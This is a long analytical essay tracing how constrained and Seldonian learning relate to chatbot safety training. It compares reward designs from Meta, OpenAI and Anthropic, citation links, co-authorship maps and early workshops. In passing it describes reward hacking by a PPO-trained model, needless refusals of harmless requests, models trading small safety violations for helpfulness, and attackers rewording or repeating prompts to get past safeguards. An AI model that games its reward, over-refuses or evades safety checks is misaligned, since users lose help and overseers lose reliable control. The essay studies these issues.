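A guarantee based on data assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs. A calculation shows how easily this can fail. Imagine a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of prompts designed to trick it. If tricks make up 2% of the test prompts, the overall rate is about 1.6%. With 2,000 prompts, the upper bound is about 4.3%, so the chatbot passes a limit of 5%. If tricks later rise to 20% of prompts, the rate becomes

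0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

and the same model now breaks the limit. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that changing prompts can weaken their guarantee, whether because harmful requests become more common or because users reword them to avoid detection.

People may change their behaviour in response to the system, without meaning any harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and then the million miles no longer show how safe the car is.

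One reply is to build the expected change into the test. Prinster and colleagues describe two Seldonian extensions that do this. In 2020, Yash Chandak and others used forecasts to anticipate how a changing environment would affect a policy, and in 2022, Stephen Giguere and others designed guarantees that still hold when the mix of people changes. In the chatbot example, a developer who is sure that tricks will never exceed 10% of prompts can calculate a worst case of 3.9%, but the test must then measure the failure rate on tricks accurately. If 2% of 2,000 test prompts are tricks, the test includes only 40 of them, and Hoeffding's margin for those 40 is 19 percentage points. The developer would need to collect many more tricks than customers normally send.

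A second reply is to keep checking after release. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when one appears. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that compare events with the world model, and a simple backup system that takes over if they don't match, because some systems, such as a car's controller on a motorway, can't safely be switched off during use. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass the checks again or stop running.

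Testing a model every week for a year takes little more than twice as many prompts per test as testing it once. Because the error probabilities add up, each of the 52 tests needs a δ of about 0.1% to keep the year's total at 5%. With 2,000 new prompts a week, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.027 to 0.042. Using about 4,600 prompts a week would bring it back to 0.027. A company with millions of customers can easily collect that many, though having people label the answers is more expensive. A weekly test can still miss a change that happens between tests, so it suits gradual shifts better than sudden ones.

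These replies work much less well against people who deliberately search for weaknesses. A low average failure rate across prompts offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can share it with everyone else. A low failure rate on that prompt doesn't help much either, because the attacker can send it repeatedly. If it produces a harmful answer one time in 10,000, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of getting at least one.

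## Why did the leading laboratories mostly use combined rewards and written rules?

University researchers gave harm its own numerical limit in Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots also wanted models to be helpful and harmless, but their papers mostly describe combining the two goals into a single score and setting out forbidden behaviour in written policies. Meta published a clear exception in 2024. The companies mainly cite needless refusals and the difficulty of writing rules in advance, but neither reason fully explains why they preferred a combined score to a numerical limit.

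### How the laboratories scored answers

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single reward model on the mixture. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot of that name, counts about 122,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in their public data. With this approach, nobody sets the penalty for harm explicitly. Its size depends partly on the proportions of the data, so adding harmlessness comparisons is roughly like raising a penalty weight.

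Meta's researchers thought that the conflict between the two goals might confuse a single reward model, which has to pick the better answer and also recognise requests that the chatbot should refuse. They therefore trained one model for helpfulness, R_h, and another for safety, R_s, using 1.4 million comparisons of their own as well as public data. The score for an answer was:

R = R_s if the prompt was tagged as risky or R_s < 0.15

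R = R_h otherwise

Training then used a rescaled version of this score, minus a KL penalty.

An answer that falls below the threshold of 0.15 is still allowed, but it is scored by the safety model instead of the helpfulness model. Suppose that on an ordinary prompt, one answer has a safety score of 0.14, while another is safe but nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Training favours the first answer because its score is higher, even though the safety model flagged it. The rule also doesn't limit how often the chatbot's answers may fall below the threshold. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

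OpenAI's researchers were also worried about excessive caution. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain that reviewers without precise instructions can teach a model to be overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some reviewers favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. The team instead broke its policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these estimates, along with some combinations of them, became the features φᵢ in the reward:

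R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

The team fitted the weights wᵢ to synthetic examples, so that ideal answers would outrank flawed ones and flawed ones would outrank unacceptable ones.

The ranking puts safety first, but the formula is a weighted sum, so a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the rules. Suppose bomb-making instructions get 3 points for helpfulness and a polite refusal gets 1. If the rules subtract 2 points from the instructions and add 2 to the refusal, the refusal wins by 3 to 1. If training later produces instructions that score 6 for helpfulness, the instructions win by 4 to 3. OpenAI almost certainly knew of the alternative when it chose this approach, since Joshua Achiam, who led the work on Constrained Policy Optimization, co-wrote the paper.

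Mu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, an average of safety and usefulness weighted toward the lower of the two. Their method scored 97.1, and training on human safety comparisons scored 91.7. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. It presumably beat the model trained on human safety comparisons because the measure also counts refusing a harmless request as a failure.

Also in 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developers show a model the relevant safety policy along with a prompt and record its reasoning and answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the first model on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to reason about the policy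 from memory. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing when it should.

Training a model to decide whether to refuse made it sensitive to wording. When a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. It refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore switched to *safe-completions*, which focus on the safety of the answer:

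r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation has an s of 0, and a minor one has a value in between. A refusal can still get a high h if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximum helpfulness within safety constraints. The formula partly achieves this, because a severe violation scores zero however helpful it is. But it still allows trade-offs for minor violations: a very helpful answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 scores higher than a fully compliant one with h = 0.6. A harmless but useless answer also scores zero, the same as a severe violation. And because training maximises the average score, it can favour risky answers. If detailed answers to some type of question are perfect nine times in ten and severe violations the tenth time, they average 0.9, which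 is higher than the 0.6 for a cautious answer.

The researchers tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment, safe-completion training was safer than refusal training on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. This is good evidence against refusal training, but it does not show how well limiting the rate of violations would have worked.

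### Meta's constrained method

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, started from an explicitly constrained problem:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ]

subject to Pr( y meets every requirement ) ≥ 1 and KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL_max

Safe RLHF limits average harm, whereas this problem requires every answer to comply. It also limits the distance from the reference model. The requirements depend on the task. A maths answer must be correct, a program must pass its tests, and a chatbot must neither give unsafe answers nor refuse harmless requests. The method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization or CGPO, works as follows:

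1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Automated judges mark each answer as passing or failing. Some are simple programs that compare a result with the known solution or run the code. Others are language models that check for problems such as false claims and unsafe content.
3. In the main version, a passing answer y gets a score of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) ), which estimates the probability that it is better than a baseline answer ȳ to the same prompt. An answer that fails any judge gets 0.
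4. The score shrinks as the answer's probability rises above what the reference model gives it, and reaches zero at a set limit. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

CGPO has no multiplier, because Xu and colleagues wanted a method that was easy to use with many constraints, and they say that methods with multipliers need extensive tuning. Apart from the adjustment for distance, their score has the same form as OpenAI's later h × s, but s can only be 0 or 1. This makes it much closer to a real constraint, because a failing answer scores zero and a passing answer always scores more. With perfect judges and a sufficiently flexible model, the best policy would never break a requirement. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the failure rate falls towards zero as training continues.

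The researchers tested three versions on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. These were the main version, a second that trained on the best passing answer to each prompt, and a third that contrasted the best passing answer with the worst failing one. The table compares them with PPO and DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The safety prompts were deliberate attacks, and the prompts that tested for false refusals included innocent questions such as how to "kill the lights".

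| Method | Safety violations | False refusals | Maths problems solved | Programs correct, no examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 46% | 0.6% |
| DPO | 2% | 17% | 45% | 59% |
| CGPO, main version | 5% | 4% | 48% | 76% |
| CGPO, best answer | 2% | 12% | 47% | 70% |
| CGPO, contrasted answers | 1% | 24% | 46% | 57% |

None of the three versions eliminated violations. The main version had the fewest false refusals but the most safety violations, while the contrasted version had the fewest safety violations but the most false refusals. The constraints were meant to prevent both kinds of failure, but the trade-off remained, probably because the judges made mistakes and training stopped well short of the ideal.

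CGPO's clearest gain over PPO was in programming, where PPO learned to exploit its reward model and its programs almost stopped working. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from the main version of CGPO, its programming also got much worse after about 180 training steps, so the judges helped. However, the judges gave CGPO information about correct answers that PPO did not have. A fairer test of the constraint would have given PPO a fixed penalty whenever its answers failed the same judges.

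CGPO counts as adopted because its problem statement cites a 2021 paper on safe reinforcement learning with the same first author, Tengyu Xu. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) later used CGPO to train models on maths problems, where answers can be checked against known solutions. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restates the constrained problem in an appendix, but its main objective has an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed weight.

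### Limits written in words

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave and why. Most of it explains principles, but it also includes a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, such as give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions another, that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic says firm rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it reserves them for especially high stakes.

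In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models behave. An earlier version had a section on balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm, and OpenAI intended that section to cover every reason for refusing a request. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes work on getting models to reason about written policies such as the Model Spec, and says that society should set the broad bounds on what AI may do.

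In principle, a hard constraint is stricter than a numerical limit, because it permits no violations and no benefit can justify an exception. But a numerical limit requires someone to specify how to measure a violation, on which prompts, and with what probability of error. For example, HC-RLHF measures harm with a learned cost model, on held-out prompts, at 90% confidence. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify any of these for its hard constraints. Measuring how often a model crosses a boundary in the Model Spec likewise requires a separate test.

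Anthropic uses its constitution mainly to shape training. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, drafts suitable answers and ranks alternatives, and future models can learn from the results. Another version of Claude therefore often judges whether an answer violates the constitution. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promises to report discrepancies, for instance in its models' system cards. In effect, Anthropic measures failures after training instead of setting a numerical limit on their rate beforehand.

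Written rules can express distinctions that are hard to capture in a single measure of harm. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not advice that would make a theft materially easier. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information it would give to someone else. But applying these rules still takes judgment, and two reviewers may disagree about what makes a crime materially easier.

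### Why not a numerical limit?

The companies do not publish all their training methods, so any explanation is provisional. Anthropic's 2026 announcement does not include a scoring rule, and Claude's training could include a numerical limit that outsiders cannot see. In their published work, the companies more often explain why they disliked their earlier methods than why they did not use constraints.

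Needless refusals are the best-documented concern. OpenAI cites them as a reason for both rule-based rewards and safe-completions, and Meta built a judge to detect them. A strict limit on harm encourages refusal if the model isn't penalized for refusing. But a developer can limit needless refusals too, as Meta did, or reward helpfulness, as Safe RLHF does. The concern therefore explains why companies would avoid using only a limit on harm, but not why they would avoid limits altogether.

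OpenAI and Anthropic also say that nobody can write every rule in advance. OpenAI argues that some values cannot be codified because there is no single moral or social norm, and that theory cannot predict every future problem. These are good arguments against relying on a long list of specific prohibitions, but weaker ones against setting a limit on a broad, learned measure of harm, because a combined reward has to recognise the same harms.

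Simplicity probably mattered too. Meta says it wanted to avoid tuning multipliers. OpenAI says only that it wants to learn how to optimise safety and capability under a "unified objective", which is not a reason to reject constraints. A single score also avoids the need for a multiplier, which can oscillate, but it is an inference that this persuaded OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another possible reason is that reward scores have no natural units. Xu and colleagues point out that scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so a score of 2 might be excellent for one question and poor for another. They give this as a reason for comparing each answer with a baseline. The same problem would make a threshold on raw scores arbitrary, but the companies do not say that this deterred them from using thresholds. A developer could avoid the problem by limiting the percentage of answers that a judge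 marks as harmful, which is easy to understand.

Enforcing a limit requires a reliable judge, and OpenAI says that safety is often contextual and harder to measure than ability at mathematics. In 2023, the safety model in *Llama 2* agreed with reviewers on only 64.5% of the pairs of answers in Meta's safety test, though it agreed on 94.3% of those where one answer was significantly better. A year later, the largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested judged about 94% of yes-or-no statements correctly, and the smallest about 44%. Poor measurement was therefore a better reason to avoid limits in 2023 than it is now, at least for properties that people can state simply.

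The companies may also have found that a tuned penalty was good enough, though none of them says so. In theory, a KL penalty with the right fixed weight leads to the same policy as a limit on KL divergence. Developers get several chances to find that weight. Meta, for example, trained five successive RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chatbot. OpenAI also describes several layers of protection, including monitoring after release, which may have made a guarantee from training seem less urgent.

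### The case for a stated limit

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often adequate, but argue that an adequate trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. If a company states that at most 1% of answers may be unsafe, others can check or contest the claim. If it states only a penalty weight, outsiders can still measure the rate but have no stated limit to compare it with. Their example is a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe answers but produces a few because doing so makes it slightly more helpful. OpenAI's formula allows this kind of exchange whenever a violation is minor.

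They also argue that tuning a penalty can take more computation than it seems to. In one experiment, researchers wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. When no solution can meet a requirement, the multiplier often keeps growing, which can help researchers spot the problem. Limits are also easier to carry over to a new model, because a 1% limit means the same thing for both models, while the effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the other scores.

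By this argument, hard constraints are the clearest case for a numerical limit, since the company has already declared them non-negotiable. But they also provide the least data for adjusting a multiplier, because violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a hard constraint once in 10,000 answers, and each training step uses 1,024 answers. About nine steps in ten will contain no violation, so the multiplier will mostly stay still or drift downwards, then jump when a violation appears. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make multipliers fluctuate, and that constrained methods don't yet work reliably without tuning. Developers could train on prompts designed to provoke violations, but the measured violation rate would no longer describe ordinary use.

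A company could gain much of the accountability of constrained learning without changing how it trains its models. It could keep the combined reward, publish a maximum violation rate for a specified set of test prompts, and withhold any model that fails a Seldonian safety test against that rate.

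## What do citations and co-authorship show?

By 2022, OpenAI's researchers were citing constrained reinforcement learning as a possible way to train chatbots, the year before anyone published a working version. The leading alignment papers are much less connected to research on safe policy improvement and fair classification. The evidence comes from reference lists and two studies of co-authorship.

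### Reference lists in 2016 and 2019

Alignment researchers knew the basic idea early. Two of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describe constrained learning almost exactly. The paper cites both under safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing something disastrous. One is the 2015 paper by Philip Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh on high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Amodei and colleagues cite it twice, for policy updates that are good with high probability and for keeping the chance of a huge loss small. The other is a 2016 paper by Felix Berkenkamp and others on tuning robots, which measures safety separately from performance and tries to stay within safety limits with high probability. Amodei and colleagues thought that adapting such methods to newer reinforcement learning systems could be a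 promising area of research.

The paper presents similar ideas elsewhere without citing those sources. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues write that a designer often really wants a system to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They suggest giving the system a limited "budget" of impact, which amounts to a cost with a threshold. They also suggest starting from a policy known to be safe and improving on it, and compare this to 2005 work on robust control. The paper's 170 references don't include Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained Markov decision processes, the standard source for costs with thresholds.

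Amodei and colleagues gave fairness one line in a closing list of related problems, between privacy and security. They asked how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate, and cited six papers, including work by Cynthia Dwork, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Richard Zemel. They expected a "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own but did not describe one. They had defined their subject as accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend, which could easily include a biased classifier. They chose to list fairness separately, and later alignment papers mostly did the same.

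Three years later, Thomas and colleagues cited the alignment literature in the opening paragraph of their *Science* paper. Besides the article by Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the danger of catastrophic harm. Their full list, including the supplement, has 214 references and notes. It covers fair classification thoroughly and includes SPIBB, the other main method of safe policy improvement, but not Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), Altman's monograph or Christiano's 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

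CPO came out in 2017, early enough to be cited in a manuscript that the journal accepted in October 2019 and that cites several papers from that year. It may be missing from the reference list because it learns by acting, whereas Philip Thomas's algorithms learn from stored data. The list does include a 2019 paper by Hoang Le, Cameron Voloshin and Yisong Yue on learning policies from stored data under constraints, so the group did follow constrained reinforcement learning where it came closest to their own problem.

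The Safety Gym paper has the opposite gaps. Ray and colleagues give 58 references, which include CPO, Altman's monograph and alignment papers by Christiano, Leike and others. None is by Philip Thomas, and none is about SPIBB or fair classification. By a comparison of the two lists, the Safety Gym and *Science* papers share only four sources:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*;
- a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by Javier García and Fernando Fernández;
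- a 2008 paper on safe exploration by Alexander Hans and others;
- the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Barto also co-wrote the *Science* paper.

The two groups' 2019 papers came out a day apart, so neither could have cited the other, but both groups could have cited earlier work. Both groups criticise methods that protect only a system's main score, but Ray and colleagues cite papers by Matteo Pirotta and Matteo Papini, while Thomas and colleagues cite their own earlier algorithm and SPIBB, among others. As far as the references show, the two groups reached the same criticism separately.

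The *Science* paper and the paper by Ray and colleagues are linked through Mohammad Ghavamzadeh. The *Science* paper thanks him and Georgios Theocharous, Philip Thomas's co-authors in 2015, for guidance on the algorithms that "initiated this line of research". Ray and colleagues cite three papers on constrained reinforcement learning by Yinlam Chow, all co-written with Ghavamzadeh. When the Peking University group later built Safe RLHF, they credited its objective to a paper by Chow and others. Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore connect safe policy improvement, constrained reinforcement learning and language models more directly than either of the better-known 2019 papers does.

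A citation can also come before a collaboration. The *Science* paper cites two papers co-written by Scott Niekum, one on safety bounds for robots that learn from demonstrations. Six years later, Niekum and Philip Thomas co-developed the method that applied high-confidence policy improvement to human feedback.

### What later alignment papers cite

Ouyang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, cite CPO once, in a discussion of open questions where they suggest "constrained optimization approaches" that would maximise the reward model's score while producing only a small number of harmful behaviours. Safe RLHF takes essentially this approach. Ouyang and colleagues also thank Joshua Achiam, the lead author of CPO, twice in their acknowledgements, for discussions and for feedback on the paper.

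Ouyang and colleagues offered the idea as one of several possible training algorithms, but they did not try it and gave no reason for leaving it for later. Their citation is therefore not a case of adoption. It does show that people at OpenAI had thought of a constraint, so OpenAI's use of a single reward was not due to nobody there having considered one.

Ouyang and colleagues' citations show no similar contact with fair classification. They cite more than a dozen papers on bias in language, but these measure or reduce stereotypes in text and do not limit differences between groups in a classifier's errors. Yet they raise a problem that fairness researchers had worked on. Their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they note that following the average preference may be wrong when a text mostly affects a minority. They suggest giving more weight to contractors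 from that group. This is a mild version of training for the worst-served group, which Hashimoto and others had studied from 2018, but they cite none of that work.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), which Yuntao Bai and Jared Kaplan drafted at Anthropic, describes training a model to be harmless with feedback that another model gives according to written principles. None of its 26 references is about constrained learning or fair classification, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the people involved were unaware of that research. The paper also doesn't cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or the Safety Gym paper, even though Dario Amodei, who helped lead the development of the reinforcement learning infrastructure behind it, had co-written both.

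Indirect citations can be misleading. *Constitutional AI* cites Ouyang and colleagues, who cite CPO, so a two-step search would report a link. But Ouyang and colleagues only mention CPO, and the method in *Constitutional AI* has no threshold or multiplier. A two-step search can find real influence, as it did for Safe RLHF, but someone has to read the papers to confirm it.

The table compares the five lists. A dash means that the cited work did not yet exist.

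| Paper | Philip Thomas's group or SPIBB | Altman's monograph or CPO | Fair classification | Christiano's 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | yes | no | yes, in one line | – |
| Safety Gym, 2019 | no | yes | no | yes |
| *Science* paper, 2019 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | no | yes, once | no | yes |
| *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | no | no | no | yes |

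The five papers are landmarks, not a random sample. Less famous papers may cite earlier work more carefully, as Prinster and others did in 2026 when they cited Seldonian work. Still, the pattern in the table fits the history of the methods. Constrained reinforcement learning had an advocate inside OpenAI, and it is the only one of the older lines of research that Ouyang and colleagues mention.

### A map of safety and ethics research

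*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are as whole fields, which comparing a few lists by hand cannot show. Its safety category includes alignment and its ethics category includes fairness, so the result bears on whether ideas from fair classification could easily have reached alignment research.

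They worked in four steps.

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security.
2. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "human feedback", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "group fairness" and "disparate impact". This left 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%.
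3. A language model therefore read each title and abstract and decided whether the main topic really was AI safety or ethics. It kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 decisions, it agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with another 94% of the time.
4. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A score of 1 made it pure safety, a score of 0 made it pure ethics, and anything between made it mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and 9% were mixed.

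They then linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 people. Of the links, 83.1% were within one community. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. If people with the same numbers of links had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about 49 would have joined the two groups.

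The labels make this gap look wider than it is. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But they score each author by combining the scores of all that author's papers. Any keyword in a joint paper therefore counts for both coauthors, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one together. The 17 links between the two sides must involve people whom the study elsewhere calls mixed, presumably assigned to whichever side they lean towards. Mixed authors make up 51% of the people in the network.

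Scoring authors by their papers also guarantees part of the result. Two people who write all their papers together always get the same score, so their link counts as within one community. Roytburg and Miller compared the 83.1% figure with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found it far too high to be due to chance. But shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers, so this check cannot separate a real preference for one's own field from the effect of the scoring. The gap is large enough that the divide is probably real, but the 83.1% does not show its true size.

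### How few people hold the two fields together?

To find the people who connect the fields, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers they had never worked with. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%.

Roytburg and Miller (2026) say in their abstract, including in the version published in July 2026, that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but their results are about authors. The results are also less surprising than they sound, because prolific people connect most co-author networks. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains, so the division between the two fields accounts for less than two percentage points.

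The same comparison weakens their claim that the connection is unusually fragile. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the share that ran through the top 1% from 58.0% to 13.2%, but with shuffled labels the share also fell, from 52.9% to 14.1%. Losing a few dozen prolific authors would therefore disrupt this network however it was divided.

Their measure of distance gives a better sense of the gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random, so the two communities are somewhat apart. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

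### What the map leaves out

For the history of constrained learning, the study has bigger gaps than these. None of its 216 keywords names constrained reinforcement learning, safe reinforcement learning or policy improvement. A paper on keeping a robot within set constraints would enter the collection only if it used another term on the lists and the language model then judged it to be about AI safety. The period it covers also begins in 2020, after most of the founding papers had appeared.

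Sorting papers by keyword can put one line of work in two categories. A Seldonian classifier that limits unfairness would probably count as ethics because of "group fairness", while the Seldonian method for chatbots would count as safety because of "human feedback". Philip Thomas would then appear to cross between communities, although the chatbot method applies the same safety test to a new problem. Some keywords are also very broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so an abstract on fair lending that mentions group fairness, disparate impact and validation would score one third and count as mixed.

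Researchers disagree about where the boundary between alignment and ethics research lies. *AI Alignment* (2023), a large survey of the field, lists robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the four objectives of alignment, and defines ethicality as upholding human norms and values. By that definition, some of the work that Roytburg and Miller label ethics is alignment research.

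Co-authorship also misses ideas that researchers get from reading each other's work. Safe RLHF took its objective from Chow's paper, but a map of collaborations would show that link only if the two groups also shared an author. The map would also leave out Achiam's conversations with Ouyang and colleagues, for which Achiam was acknowledged but not listed as an author. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are noisy and hard to interpret, but they say their results measure social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of intellectual exchange.

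One of their proposals, a shared benchmark, would bring back ideas from fair classification. A model would have to resist attempts to get around its safeguards while also satisfying group fairness constraints. Agarwal's and Zafar's groups solved this kind of constrained problem for classifiers, but somebody would first have to decide what equal treatment means for open-ended text.

Social science PhD students have also begun a smaller map of AI safety alone. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, partly from reading lists by well-known researchers. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the top three institutions by number of papers, but they were much less central than the leading universities because their researchers collaborated more with one another.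 If that holds up, outside ideas may reach company researchers more through reading and hiring than through joint papers. The students describe the map as provisional and have asked for corrections. Readers replied that 200 papers is a small sample and that it leaves out much work from non-profit fellowship programmes, which could make universities look more central than they are.

### What nobody has measured

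Neither map tracks constrained learning itself. No study appears to have counted how many papers on aligning language models cite the constrained learning research of 2015 to 2019, or how many of those citations reflect actual use. Total citation counts would not answer either question, because they count a robotics paper that compares its method with CPO the same as a language model paper that borrows CPO's update or one that mentions CPO among ideas for future work.

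A useful study could work backwards from papers on training language models under explicit limits, which are still few enough to read. Researchers could look for the older research in those papers' references and in the references of the works they cite, and record whether each paper uses an older method, compares its own method with one or only mentions it. They could then ask the authors where they got the idea, as Teplitskiy and others did in their survey of citations. Only that last step could reliably distinguish someone who rediscovered the multiplier from someone who learned it in a lecture and didn't cite it.

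## Which workshops, funders and careers connected the groups?

The groups in this history seldom met, so they had few chances to influence one another except through joint papers and citations. Fairness researchers had their own workshop from 2014 and a conference from 2018. Fairness was not among the listed topics of the main workshops where alignment researchers gathered in 2016 and 2017. The clearest attempt to bring the groups together was a one-day event in New Orleans in May 2019. A few individuals did more to connect them, though most of the well-known people who moved to AI companies stopped using their old methods.

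### Fairness researchers build their own conference

NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists Moritz Hardt, who later helped define equalized odds, and Solon Barocas as organisers of the first FAT/ML workshop, held on 12 December 2014 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference then called NIPS. They were responding to a 2014 White House report which warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. According to NeurIPS, they treated fairness both as a constraint on using machine learning in practice and as a problem that might have computational solutions. They asked which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, and how a classifier could remain accurate without discriminating. Zafar's and Agarwal's groups later answered the second question with numerical limits.

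By February 2018 there was enough interest for a separate conference in New York, called FAT*. Its organisers expected more than 450 people and had chosen 17 papers, according to the conference, which is now called ACM FAccT. One of the two prize-winning papers, by Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer and provided an algorithm for making that trade-off. The other, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, studied risk predictions for calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania.

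The original workshop continued for a while, holding its fifth meeting, FAT/ML (2018), in Stockholm that July. Google's *Fairness in ML Workshop* (2018) was a smaller meeting in September for about 30 academics and 30 Google researchers and engineers. Its organisers were Maya Gupta, who had worked with Cotter on constraints for classifiers, and D. Sculley, who had spoken at an alignment-related workshop two years earlier. In December, NeurIPS hosted the *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, which was billed as a complement to FAT/ML.

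The conference soon broadened beyond computer science. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), an attendee's account of that year's meeting in Barcelona, describes new tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions for criticising the field's blind spots. The conference took the name FAccT immediately afterwards. The broader scope suited a subject that depends on law and social context, but it probably gave fairness researchers less reason to attend workshops about reward functions and robots.

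### Where alignment researchers met

From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held talks and weekend workshops in Berkeley. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists the four weekly themes as transparency, robustness, specifying preferences, and agents that interact. Paul Christiano spoke about training an aligned reinforcement learning agent, a year before the paper on learning from human preferences. Stuart Russell and Jan Leike also gave talks.

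Two speakers used constraints, though nobody spoke about constrained Markov decision processes or fair classification. Tom Everitt proposed restricting an agent's actions so that it would have no incentive to tamper with its own reward sensor. The restriction depended on the agent's beliefs, so the designer did not have to list which actions counted as tampering. Jaan Altosaar presented a general way to constrain a statistical model's parameters while fitting it. Neither approach resembles measuring harm separately and keeping it below a threshold.

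Six days after the colloquium ended, the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild took place at the ICML machine learning conference in New York. Three of its six organisers had taken part in the colloquium: Tom Dietterich, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, who had devised quantilizers. In the call for papers, Jacob Steinhardt (2016) invited approaches that were principled or could provide performance guarantees. Philip Thomas's algorithms fit that description well. Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out two days before the workshop and cites Thomas's 2015 work, so at least one organiser probably knew about that work.

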